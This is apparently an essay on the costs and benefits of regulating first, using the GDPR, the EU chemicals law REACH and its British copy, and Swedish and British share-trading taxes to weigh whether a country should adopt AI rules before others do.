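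### A market of 450 million and a market of 5 million

Suppose the EU, with about 450 million people, and a country of 5 million are each considering the same AI rule. A company sells its product in markets with 2 billion people in total, including whichever one adopts the rule, and earns €1 a year per resident. A compliant version costs it an extra 10 cents per resident. The company can sell that version everywhere, keep a separate version for the market with the rule, or leave that market. Keeping a separate version costs €300 million a year if the rule requires retraining the model, but €2 million if it requires a label. All the figures are invented.

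| Rule and market | Comply everywhere | Keep a separate version | Leave | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, 450 million people | €200m | €345m | €450m | Comply everywhere |
| Retraining, 5 million people | €200m | €300.5m | €5m | Leave |
| Label, 450 million people | €200m | €47m | €450m | Keep a separate version |
| Label, 5 million people | €200m | €2.5m | €5m | Keep a separate version |

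The retraining rule spreads worldwide if the large market adopts it, but if the small country adopts it, that country loses the product. The label rule does not spread from either market, and both keep the product. A small country can therefore go first with rules that need only cheap, local changes. For rules that require deep changes to a product, it does better to join others or follow a large market. In this example, a group of countries with more than 200 million people in total would be enough to make the company comply everywhere.

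Once the large market has adopted the retraining rule, the small country can copy it without losing the product, because the company already sells a compliant version. The small country also gains less from copying the rule, since its residents already have the safer version. Its own law would mainly protect them from companies that do not sell in the large market. If the small country wrote a slightly different rule that required more retraining, it would risk losing the product again.

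Britain has about 70 million people, so on these figures it would lose the product if it adopted the retraining rule alone. But if compliance cost 3 cents per resident instead of 10, complying everywhere would cost €60 million, and the company would stay to keep the €70 million it earns in Britain. The outside testing that Reynolds rejected might not require a different product. If it cost the company €20 million a year, the company would stay in Britain but leave the country of 5 million. Reynolds's argument therefore depends on what a test would cost developers and what they earn in Britain, as well as on where they are based.

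The example leaves out the company's wish to discourage other countries from copying the rule. Leaving the small country might be a cheap way to warn larger ones, since it would cost the company only €5 million a year, compared with €450 million for leaving the EU. A small country that moves first therefore has more to fear from developers than the EU does. The EU has more to fear from foreign governments, such as the US government, because its rules can change what their companies sell everywhere, while a rule in a country of 5 million barely affects those companies.

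## Data protection: what the GDPR cost Europe and how far it spread

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use someone's data. It must let people see, correct, delete or move their data, and it must design its products to protect that data. The law applies to any company that processes the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is larger. By April 2022 they had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, according to *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022).

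The United States had no comparable federal law, so American companies that sold only at home could avoid costs that European companies had to pay. Economists have measured several of those costs, but most of their studies don't separate the first-mover penalty, P, from the ordinary cost of compliance, C. P includes only the losses that would have disappeared if the United States and other large markets had passed the same law.

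### Apps that left the Google Play store

Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps used to disappear each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The store lost about a third of its apps within a few quarters, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of about 3.3%, so consumers lost little. The drop in new apps mattered more. Developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also meant fewer successes, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. The economists estimated that the value consumers get from apps would be 32% lower in the long run, not counting any privacy benefit that consumers don't notice. There was some privacy benefit, since the share of new apps asking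 for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because the GDPR affected developers almost everywhere. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Apps that left the German version of the store also left the versions for countries outside the EU.

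Such similar figures could mean that the GDPR hurt developers everywhere, or that something else removed the apps. The most obvious alternative is Google, which said it had taken down more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google changed its policies long before or long after May 2018. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely as other apps to disappear in the next quarter, but Google could have produced the same pattern by removing intrusive apps.

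The evidence on new apps is stronger, because launches also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google does not control. But launches had begun to fall before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app market was maturing. A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

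Whichever explanation is right, little of the loss looks like a penalty for moving first. If Google removed the apps, the GDPR did not cause their disappearance. If the GDPR was responsible, developers elsewhere suffered about as much as European ones, and Europeans did not lose apps that other people could still download. Developers would also have had to pay for compliance if every country had passed the law.

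### Venture investment

The best evidence of a first-mover penalty comes from investment in young technology companies. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European companies with American ones, and the published version added companies in the rest of the world. The data came from Crunchbase and VentureXpert, two databases of investment deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. According to DCI, a group that supported the research, the number of monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 33.8%.

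If both figures are right, total investment was about half of what it would otherwise have been. The timing and pattern of the fall point to the GDPR, though a fall that large seems a lot to attribute to a privacy law in its first year. The published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that investment fell mostly after the law took effect in 2018, and much less after the EU passed it in 2016. The fall was largest for companies that were newer, that depended on data or that sold to consumers.

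A comparison between Europe and the United States still can't show how much of the fall was a first-mover penalty. Suppose investors put 100 a year into each market before the law, and that the law has these effects (the figures are invented):

| | Investment in the EU | Investment in the US |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 100 | 100 |
| Law in the EU only | 85 | 105 |
| Same law in both | 90 | 90 |

When only the EU has the law, European investment is 20 lower than American investment. Europe has lost 15 of that, and the United States has gained the other 5 from money that moved there. Europe would lose 10 even if the United States had the same law, since investors expect lower profits from companies with higher costs. The first-mover penalty is therefore the remaining 5 of Europe's loss, a quarter of the gap. The same gap could also appear if no money moved and Europe lost 20, and then there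 would be no penalty.

A later study gives some evidence that part of the real fall was a penalty. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that established American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to be the only investor in them. A lead investor has to assess the company and organise the financing, which is harder when the company operates under an unfamiliar law. If the United States had passed the same law, American investors would have had to learn it anyway. Europe's loss of these investors is therefore mostly part of the penalty, P. The loss may matter beyond the money, because young companies also lose the investors' judgement and contacts.

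### Data storage and production costs

The GDPR made European companies use less data but raised their total costs very little. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. The European companies cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American ones. The economists calculated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data.

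Because data is a small part of most companies' spending, this raised production costs by only 0.1–0.6%. The burden is much heavier for a company whose business is data. If data made up a third of its costs, a 22% rise in the cost of data would add about 7% to its total costs.

Nearly all of this is ordinary compliance cost. Deleting a customer's records would cost a French retailer just as much if American retailers had to do it too. The French retailer might compete better if its American rivals had the same cost, but a cost difference of less than 1% can't put most companies at a large disadvantage. Some of the fall in storage also counts towards the rule's benefit, B, because one purpose of the GDPR is to stop companies keeping data they don't need.

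### Companies outside Europe paid too

The GDPR also reduced the profits of foreign companies that serve Europeans. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies around the world that depended to different degrees on EU customers, and found that the law reduced technology companies' profits by 2.1% but did not reduce their sales. This suggests that companies kept their customers but spent more to serve them.

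An earlier version of the study, Frey and Presidente's *The GDPR effect*, found larger losses, with companies that sold to the EU losing 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. The 8% isn't directly comparable with the later profit figure because it covers all sectors. But a data law would probably hurt technology companies more than most, so the much lower later figure for them suggests that the result depends heavily on the method. The earlier version also measured exposure by industry and country, so an Indian software company counted as exposed if India's software industry sold a lot to Europe, even if that company sold nothing there.

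If foreign companies also pay to comply with the GDPR when they serve Europeans, European companies are at less of a disadvantage in their own market. But European companies still tend to make a larger share of their sales in Europe, so the law reduces their profits by a larger share. The first-mover penalty is therefore smaller than the total loss of profit, but probably not zero.

### How many countries have a privacy law

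Most countries now have a data privacy law. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, more recently counted such laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering more than 6.6 billion people. Jurisdictions need not be countries, so the difference between the two counts may not reflect new national laws.

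The GDPR can't be the reason most of these countries have a privacy law. Greenleaf found that an average of 5.4 countries a year had passed their first privacy law since 2020, up from a long-run average of 3.3. At the faster rate, about 27 countries did so between 2020 and the end of 2024, so roughly 145 had a law before 2020. The increase is consistent with European influence but doesn't prove it.

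The GDPR may have had more effect on the content of laws than on their number. In a companion article, *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded that revisions of existing laws had become more important than new laws. Albania, for example, replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 with one that explicitly follows the GDPR, according to CEPA. But Albania wants to join the EU and would have to adopt EU data protection law anyway, so its new law is weak evidence that the EU's market power persuades other governments to copy its rules. CEPA says countries outside Europe have preferred European-style laws because many share Europe's concerns about privacy and because they want data to keep flowing to and from Europe.

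### Adequacy decisions reward countries for copying

Schwartz and Peifer (2017) explain in *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law* that the EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries that lack sufficient privacy protection, including the United States. The European Commission can lift most of these restrictions with an adequacy decision, a formal finding that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without such a decision, companies in that country usually have to sign special contracts with the companies that send them data.

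Adequacy decisions can make it worthwhile for a country to copy a law that it would otherwise reject. Suppose a GDPR-style law would cost a country 10 and give its residents better privacy worth 8. The country would lose 2 by adopting it. But if easier access to European data is worth 5 to its companies, it gains 3. It has no reason to wait for a third country, because the EU alone grants that access.

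Only a large market can use this method well. Many companies want data about the EU's 450 million residents, but the same offer from a country of 5 million would persuade hardly anyone. The EU can also take the reward away, as its highest court did in 2015 and 2020 when it struck down two arrangements for data transfers to American companies.

Countries can get EU approval for data transfers without copying the whole GDPR. Japan got it in 2019 after agreeing to extra protection for data from Europe. In 2023 the Commission approved transfers to American companies that sign up to a set of privacy commitments, although the United States still had no general federal privacy law. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, argues that the usual picture of the EU as the world's "privacy cop", acting alone through its market power, is too simple. The Japanese and American cases support this view,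 because the EU negotiated with each country over what that country would do.

### Do Americans get European privacy?

The GDPR could also spread if companies chose to follow it everywhere, which is the de facto Brussels effect. Google and Facebook introduced new privacy policies worldwide that seemed to comply with the GDPR. But the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter wrote in ProMarket that the two companies were "outliers, not the norm". Frankenreiter's study, *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017, six months before the GDPR took effect. The final version, *Cost-Based California Effects*, found that most American online services treat American and European consumers differently.

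Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem to contradict this. They read and classified the privacy policies on companies' American and European websites and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. The results support the idea that companies do this to save the cost of following different standards, but not the idea that they fear punishment if European residents turn out to fall under the American policy.

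Both findings may be right, because a company can publish one policy worldwide that gives extra rights only to Europeans. The samples may also differ. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that companies with a physical presence in the EU were more likely to extend European standards to Americans, perhaps because their compliance staff share methods across borders. An American website with no European office has less reason to do so.

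A lawyer can also add a separate paragraph for European visitors to a privacy policy at little cost, so by Bradford's conditions rules on privacy policies should not spread far. Maintaining two versions of an app costs more, which would explain why apps that left the German store also left stores outside Europe. If so, the GDPR had more effect on which apps people outside Europe could get than on the privacy rights that websites gave them.

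### The EU's plan to loosen the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen parts of the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covers cookies, data sharing and AI. The EU has since amended its AI Act separately. The Commission expects the whole package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). That is about €11 per EU resident in total, and only part of it would come from the GDPR changes.

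The most disputed change would narrow the definition of personal data. Information that someone could use to identify a person would no longer always count as personal, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the member states opposed this change.

The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or something similar). Their version would let companies use some sensitive data to train AI models if they had safeguards. It would also let websites use certain cookies without asking for consent, for example to measure audience size.

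Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on a position. Its members proposed many changes, and the privacy campaign group noyb analysed over 1,000 of them in its *Ranking* (2026). On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament had paused because its largest political group, the EPP, was divided. The GDPR was therefore still unchanged more than a year after the Commission's proposal.

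Judging by the proposal, the Commission thinks the GDPR costs too much, but not necessarily that Europe should have waited for other countries. The EU can shorten its cookie rules or simplify its paperwork regardless of US law. A lighter law would also reduce any disadvantage European companies have against American ones, and ministers have promised that the package will improve competitiveness, but most of the expected savings are in ordinary compliance costs. The slow negotiations also show that correcting a law can take years even when the institution that proposed it wants to.

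### What Europe gained and lost by going first

None of the cost studies puts a money value on better privacy, so they can't show whether the GDPR was worth adopting. They are more useful for judging whether Europe should have waited. If B is the same whatever other countries do, waiting for them makes sense only when B lies between C and C + P.

That range narrows as the penalty shrinks. If compliance costs 80 and the penalty is 5, a government should wait only if it values the benefit at 80 to 85. The evidence on apps, data storage and profits suggests that most of the GDPR's cost was compliance. Someone who thinks the GDPR was a mistake should therefore usually argue for a lighter law or none, rather than for the same law later. Waiting for the United States would also have taken a long time. NYU Law's *Catching Spills* notes that American federal data protection remained weak years after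 the GDPR took effect.

Venture investment is the main exception. The companies that lost the most investment were new, depended on data and sold to consumers. Many AI start-ups fit that description, so a country that adopts a broad AI law first might lose investment even if large foreign companies keep selling there. It could reduce that risk without waiting for other countries by exempting small companies from the most expensive duties.

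The GDPR is less useful for judging Britain's fear of losing access to frontier models. The apps that disappeared were mostly little-used ones that their developers withdrew everywhere, whereas an AI developer that withheld its best model from Britain would still be selling a valuable product elsewhere. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying out of it.

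## Chemicals: REACH and the countries that followed it

The EU adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), its main law on chemicals, in December 2006. REACH affects foreign companies that want to sell in Europe, as the GDPR does. Unlike the GDPR, it also produced a large collection of test results that other countries would like to use.

### How REACH works

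Before REACH, European authorities assessed the risks of chemicals themselves, and they were slow. About 100,000 substances had been on the market since before 1981, and only a fifth of them had enough public data for a basic check, according to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH and review of certain elements* (2018). REACH gave companies the job of showing that their chemicals were safe to use. It has four parts:

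1. **Registration.** A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a file on its hazards and uses. Larger quantities require more tests. A company that has not registered a substance cannot sell it, a rule known as "no data, no market".
2. **Evaluation.** ECHA and national authorities check whether the information is sufficient, and can demand more.
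3. **Authorisation.** The EU lists certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. Companies then need permission to use them.
4. **Restriction.** The EU can ban a substance or limit its use for everyone.

Registration is much less demanding than licensing, because nobody has to approve the substance before it goes on sale. Companies that sell the same substance usually register it jointly and share the cost of the tests. The test results belong to the companies that paid for them, which later became a problem for Britain.

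### Moving the factory does not avoid registration

REACH meets Bradford's condition that the target of a rule cannot escape it by moving. If a German company moves its factory to India and keeps selling its chemical in Europe, someone still has to register it as an import. About half of the registrations ECHA received between 2008 and 2016 were for substances that nobody made in the EU.

The authorisation rules are easier to avoid because they don't cover finished goods from abroad. A European factory needs permission to coat metal parts with a listed chemical, but a factory outside the EU can use the same chemical and ship the coated parts to Europe without permission. The European Commission accepted that this could be harming European companies.

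That harm is a first-mover penalty, P, but the EU can reduce it without waiting for other countries by also restricting the substance in imported goods. The Commission listed more effective restrictions among its most urgent tasks.

European manufacturers must also register what they make even if they export all of it, which adds to their costs in markets outside Europe.

### What REACH cost

The Commission had expected registration and the passing of safety information between companies to cost €1.7 billion over the first two registration deadlines. Its 2018 review put the actual cost at €2.3–2.6 billion, or 35–53% more. The Commission still estimated the possible benefits to health and the environment at about €100 billion over 25 to 30 years.

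The benefits figure is a projection and is much less certain than the costs. A tenth of it would cover what companies spent on the first two deadlines, but they also paid for a third deadline in 2018 and for authorisations and restrictions. Many registration files lacked data the law required, so the public got less information than it should have.

While the EU was drafting REACH, industry groups warned of heavy job losses and production leaving Europe. The Commission found that companies registered on time without major disruption to the market, which counts against the most alarming forecasts. A slow decline is harder to rule out. The EU's share of world chemical sales fell from 32% in 1995 to 15% in 2015, but the fall began long before REACH, and China's growth and cheap American energy explain at least part of it. Europe's chemical sales rose from €458 billion in 2005 to €519 billion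 in 2015.

The evidence on innovation is also mixed. In a 2015 business survey carried out for the Commission, 35% of companies said REACH had reduced their capacity to innovate, 11% said it had increased it, and 54% noticed no real effect. These are the opinions of companies that had to pay to comply, so they may overstate the harm. REACH also relaxed some earlier rules on new substances, requiring less information on those sold in small quantities and giving research a broader exemption. The Commission believes these changes encouraged companies to develop new chemicals.

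Smaller companies found compliance harder than large ones did. Nearly a third of the companies surveyed, including ones that only use chemicals, said that a substance they dealt in had been withdrawn because of registration costs. Most companies absorbed the costs, but 19–22% raised their prices, according to the *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), an impact assessment by Defra, Britain's environment department.

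It is unclear how much of this was a first-mover penalty. In *Development of REACH*, a review for the German Environment Agency, Ciatti, Vencovsky and colleagues (2021) found that the effects on trade were poorly researched. They found no study that weighed European producers' higher costs against their gains when other countries adopted similar rules.

### South Korea, Turkey and the United States

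Ciatti and colleagues say South Korea, China and Canada have in some respects taken REACH as a standard. The Commission also claims influence on South Korea and China, but says their laws still differ from REACH in important ways.

South Korea passed its law, widely known as K-REACH, in 2013, and it took effect in 2015. It copies the EU's basic duty to register chemicals, with larger quantities requiring more data. At first, companies had to register existing chemicals only if the government had put them on a list of 510. In 2019, South Korea extended the duty to all existing chemicals sold in quantities of a tonne or more a year, with deadlines running to 2030. It was stricter than the EU on new chemicals, requiring registration from 100 kilograms a year, but raised that threshold to the EU's one tonne in 2025.

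South Korea acted later, so it could learn from Europe's first two registration deadlines, in 2010 and 2013. By then, European companies had tested or gathered data on many of the most widely used chemicals, and Korean companies could buy access to those results instead of repeating the tests. It is hard to say how much this saved them.

In 2011 South Korean health officials linked fatal lung injuries to disinfectants that people added to their humidifiers. If South Korea had legislated earlier, the law might have forced companies to test these products, though only if it had covered that use. The deaths also gave South Korea its own reason to legislate, so European influence does not fully explain K-REACH.

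Turkey issued a close copy of REACH in 2017. It is a candidate for EU membership and has a customs union with the EU, so it had more reason than most countries to copy European law. The law was still hard to carry out, and in 2023 Turkey postponed that year's registration deadline to a series of dates between 2026 and 2030.

It is less clear that REACH influenced the United States. Congress reformed the main American chemicals law in 2016, ten years after the EU adopted REACH. The reform requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review existing chemicals and to rule on each new one before it goes on sale. It does not require companies to register data on every existing chemical, which is the central duty in REACH. American exporters already had to meet the European rules, which may have weakened their opposition to reform. But companies also had a reason to support reform that did not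 depend on REACH, because American states were passing their own chemicals laws and companies wanted a federal law that would override some of them.

### Britain kept the law but lost the data

Britain had applied REACH for years as an EU member, so it already knew the law well when it copied it almost unchanged after Brexit. UK REACH replaced the EU version in England, Scotland and Wales at the end of 2020, while Northern Ireland stayed under EU REACH.

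But the new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did not receive the European data. About 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, and companies would have to register them again. Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) puts the one-off cost under the original rules at about £2 billion by 2030, with a range of £1.3–3.3 billion.

The estimated cost of the British copy is close to what companies across the whole EU spent on the first two deadlines, although Britain has about a seventh as many people. The original law cost about €5 per EU resident, and the British copy would have cost about £30 per resident. The two estimates cover different years and slightly different tasks, but those differences are too small to explain the gap. A toxicity study costs the same whatever the country's population, so a small country pays far more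 per person if it cannot share one.

British companies would have spent most of the £2 billion buying access to existing test results from the European consortia that owned them, rather than paying for new tests. For the world as a whole, much of this would have been a transfer between companies, but for Britain it would have been a loss. The consortia have a fair claim to some payment, because otherwise their members would pay for all the research and their competitors could use it for free.

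In the lone mover's payoff, this cost is part of C, not P. The EU had already adopted the rule, so Britain was not acting alone, and more countries with similar laws would not have made the data cheaper.

### Ten years of postponed deadlines

The government has responded by repeatedly postponing the deadline for companies to submit their data. The first three rows of this table come from Defra's *Consultation on Extending the UK REACH Transitional Registration Submission Deadlines* (2025), and the last from HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)*.

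| When the government set the deadlines | Deadlines (October of each year) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2021 |
| 2020 | 2023, 2025 and 2027 |
| 2023 | 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| 2026 | 2029, 2030 and 2031 |

The latest change took effect on 6 August 2026, according to CIRS Group, a chemicals consultancy. The earliest deadline, which covers the most dangerous substances and those sold in the largest quantities, has moved by eight years since 2019, and the last deadline has moved by ten.

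The government postponed the deadlines in 2023 to give itself time to design a cheaper system. The work then took longer than expected, partly because Labour paused it after the 2024 election to consider its approach to chemicals and a wider reset of relations with the EU. Britain was therefore waiting partly for the outcome of talks with the EU, which had regulated first.

Defra acknowledged that, until the deadlines pass, companies don't have to show that they understand the risks of the substances they sell, and that this could endanger health and the environment. It estimated the net benefit of the latest delay at £83 million, mostly because companies would pay the same costs later. That figure doesn't include the cost of any harm to health in the meantime.

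The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks such estimates, accepted the case for delay but asked why Britain needs a separate system at all if HSE can consult European data in the meantime (RPC, 2026). It also suggested considering what would happen if Britain simply adopted EU decisions while it waited.

### The British position in late 2026

The government moved some way towards that suggestion in March 2026, when it said it would follow EU decisions on chemicals unless it had "compelling reasons to diverge". Defra admitted that UK REACH had worked much more slowly than the European version, and that the resulting differences had hurt British companies that trade closely with Europe.

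Under the new model, a company will submit its conclusions about a substance's hazards, such as whether it causes cancer, without the full studies behind them, though HSE will be able to ask for those later. In 2024 Defra expected an earlier version of this model to save companies about £1.4 billion net over ten years. The final version should save more, because the government has dropped a plan to ask for extra details on how people use chemicals and come into contact with them.

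The model is not yet law. The government consulted on the draft legal text until 10 November 2026 (Jackson, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*, 2026). A minister told MPs that HSE also planned to adopt six new European hazard classes but had not yet consulted the public on them (UK Parliament, *Chemicals*, 2026).

ECHA publishes many of the hazard conclusions on its website, but it is still unclear whether a British company may legally use them in a registration without the owner's consent. BASA (2026), which represents adhesive and sealant makers, warned in April that the savings could fall short unless the government gave guidance on this. Substances registered in the EU since Britain left get no relief and may require a second set of tests, some of them on animals. An alliance of chemical trade associations estimates that duplicate registration could still cost over £500 million,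 according to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH reform falls short as industry warns of £500m+ compliance bill*. The alliance wants Britain to recognise EU registrations in full, so it has an interest in a high figure.

An agreement with the EU could give HSE access to the REACH data, but Britain does not have one. The three agreements from the November 2026 summit cover food standards, emissions trading and a youth scheme instead, according to the House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026). The food agreement, planned to start in March 2028, will bring British rules on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, into line with the EU's, as Blue Frog Scientific's *GB Biocides Regulation is Changing for UK/EU Alignment* explains.

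### What a follower needs from a first mover

Being able to reuse the first mover's data matters as much to a follower as being able to read the law. Britain had the text of REACH, officials who knew it and companies that had already complied with it, but it still could not complete a register in the decade after Brexit.

| What the follower needs | Does Britain have it? |
|---|---|
| The text of the law | Yes |
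| The first mover's decisions | Yes, and it plans to follow most of them |
| Conclusions about each substance | Many are public, but the right to reuse them is unclear |
| The studies behind the conclusions | Only where a company owns them or pays for access |

A follower can do without the studies if it trusts the first mover's decisions. This saves money and is probably sensible for most of the 20,000 substances. But the follower then repeats any mistakes, and many of the European files were incomplete. It also cannot easily justify a different decision, because it lacks the evidence to show the first mover was wrong.

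This weakens the case for letting another country go first with AI rules. If the EU required developers to test their models and kept the results confidential, a country that later copied the law would have to repeat the tests or accept the EU's conclusions. AI test results also go out of date much faster than a study of a solvent's toxicity, so that country would need continuing access to new results.

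A government that postpones an AI rule to learn from a first mover should therefore negotiate access to the test results early, because access is harder to arrange once companies own the data and can charge for it. The first mover can help by passing a law that lets its regulators share results with their foreign counterparts while protecting trade secrets.

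## Finance: business that can move, and rules that wait for each other

A chemical company can't avoid REACH by moving its factory, because someone still has to register what it sells in Europe. Share trading is much easier to move. An investor who wants to avoid a tax on trades in Stockholm can buy the same shares through a broker in London. So if going first ever puts a country at a large disadvantage, that should show up in finance.

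### Sweden's tax on share trading

Sweden taxed share trading from January 1984 until December 1991. At first, investors paid 0.5% of the shares' value when buying and another 0.5% when selling. In July 1986 parliament doubled both rates, bringing the combined tax to 2%. Barr and Sellin, two economists at Sweden's central bank, write in *Throwing sand in the gears* that the main economic reason for the tax was the budget deficit. There was also a political motive. Campbell and Froot (1994) recount in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* that supporters objected to bright young people earning so much for work that seemed unproductive.

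The tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so a foreign investor could avoid it by using a broker elsewhere. At the 1986 rates, a foreigner who bought a million kronor of Ericsson shares through a Swedish broker and later sold them at the same price owed 20,000 kronor in tax, but would have owed nothing through a London broker. Avoiding the tax was harder for Swedish investors, who first had to set up a company or residence abroad and pay a heavy charge on the money they moved there. Campbell and Froot concluded that foreigners tended to move their trading abroad, while Swedes tended to trade less.

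*Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market* (Umlauf, 1993) found that a large proportion of trading moved to London when Sweden's transaction tax rose to 2%. *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a Canadian background paper, reports Umlauf's finding that the 11 most traded classes of shares lost 60% of their trading to London. Those shares made up half of all Swedish share trading, so about 30% of the total left. By 1990, more than half of the total had gone.

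Campbell and Froot's figures are lower. In 1990, an average of 56% of trading in large Swedish companies still took place in Stockholm. But this average gives every company the same weight, and Ericsson, the most heavily traded, had only 23% of its trading in Stockholm in 1989. So the share of all trading that had left was probably larger than their average suggests.

The tax may not explain all of the trading in London. Campbell and Froot's data begin in 1988, so they don't show how much trading took place abroad before the tax. In 1992, the first full year without the tax, 44% of trading in the average company's shares still took place abroad, either because business was slow to return or because some of it would have gone to London anyway.

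The records of large American investment institutions show more clearly how fast investors learned to avoid the tax. In 1987 they paid Sweden an average of 1.36% in tax for buying and selling shares, about two-thirds of the official rate. By 1990 they paid 0.26%, although the rate had not changed and they traded Swedish shares about as much as before.

### Why the tax on bonds failed too

In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt, at much lower rates. The tax on buying and selling a bond with more than five years to run was only 0.03%. Even so, bond trading in the first week was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987. Trading in futures, contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, was down by 98%. The comparison spans the stock market crash of October 1987, so the tax may not explain the whole fall. But trading recovered after the government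 abolished the tax in April 1990, which suggests that the tax caused much of the fall.

Most of this business stayed in Sweden. Investors switched to untaxed contracts that paid much the same as the taxed ones, such as private forward agreements instead of futures. The finance ministry had expected the tax on debt to raise 1,500 million kronor a year, but it raised about 50 million.

Little of this loss was a first-mover penalty, P, because investors could have made the same switch if every country had copied the Swedish tax. Sweden could have taxed the substitutes without waiting for other countries. But Campbell and Froot caution that trading stayed in Sweden because the untaxed contracts there were even cheaper than going abroad. If Sweden had taxed those too, more of the business might have left.

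### Why Sweden gave up

When the government abolished the tax on debt, it pointed to the fall in trading. It also argued that Sweden needed a national bond market more than before, because the country had lifted its controls on moving money abroad. The government halved the tax on shares in January 1991 and abolished it that December. Barr and Sellin report that by then the government was worried that thin trading hurt small investors and made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. Sweden was also preparing to join the European single market, and the European Commission had discussed making member states abolish such taxes.

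The tax on shares had raised much more than the tax on debt, about 4 billion kronor by 1988. But according to *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a fall in capital gains tax revenue offset almost all of this. The budget was balanced by 1991, so the government also needed the money less.

When trading leaves a country that taxes it, the country's brokers lose business, which adds to P, and its government collects less tax, which reduces the benefit, B. The trades that Swedish investors stopped making altogether belong to the ordinary cost, C, because they would have stopped even if London had the same tax. Anyone who thought that Swedes traded too much would have counted the loss of those trades as a benefit.

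### Britain taxed the share instead of the broker

Britain has taxed share purchases for decades without losing much of the trading to other countries. Its stamp duty is a tax on registering the ownership of shares in British companies. Buyers who want a secure legal claim to their shares have to pay it wherever they trade (Matheson, 2011, *Taxing Financial Transactions*, International Monetary Fund).

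| | Swedish tax on shares, 1986–90 | British stamp duty since 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the tax bill | Using a Swedish broker | Registering ownership of a British share |
| Official cost of buying and later selling | 2% | 0.5% |
| Could foreigners avoid it by trading abroad? | Yes | Mostly not |
| What large American institutions paid | 1.36% in 1987, 0.26% in 1990 | Close to 0.5% |

*Financial Transactions Taxes* describes non-residents as exempt from the British duty, but that is hard to square with what the American institutions paid.

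The lower British rate is part of the explanation, since investors had less to gain from avoiding the tax. But Sweden's tax on bonds drove away most of the trading at a far lower rate, so a low rate is not enough to keep trading in place if people can easily switch to something untaxed.

British investors have found substitutes too. In a contract for difference, two parties settle the change in a share's price in cash and nobody buys the share, so they owe no duty. By 2009 such contracts accounted for 40% of trading on the London Stock Exchange. Matheson cites an estimate that exemptions left only about 20% of share trading there subject to the duty. The duty still raised an average of £3.3 billion a year from 2000, and cost less than a tenth of a penny per pound to collect.

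Britain has relaxed the duty where business can move most easily. In November 2025 the government announced, in *Stamp Duty Reserve Tax* (2025), a three-year exemption for newly listed companies. The accounting firm KPMG says the aim was to encourage companies to list in London. A draft law of July 2026 would replace stamp duty on shares with a new tax in 2027, but KPMG notes that the new tax would keep the 0.5% rate and still apply mainly to British shares. A company that has not yet chosen a stock exchange can easily list elsewhere, whereas someone who wants shares in an established British company has to buy British shares.

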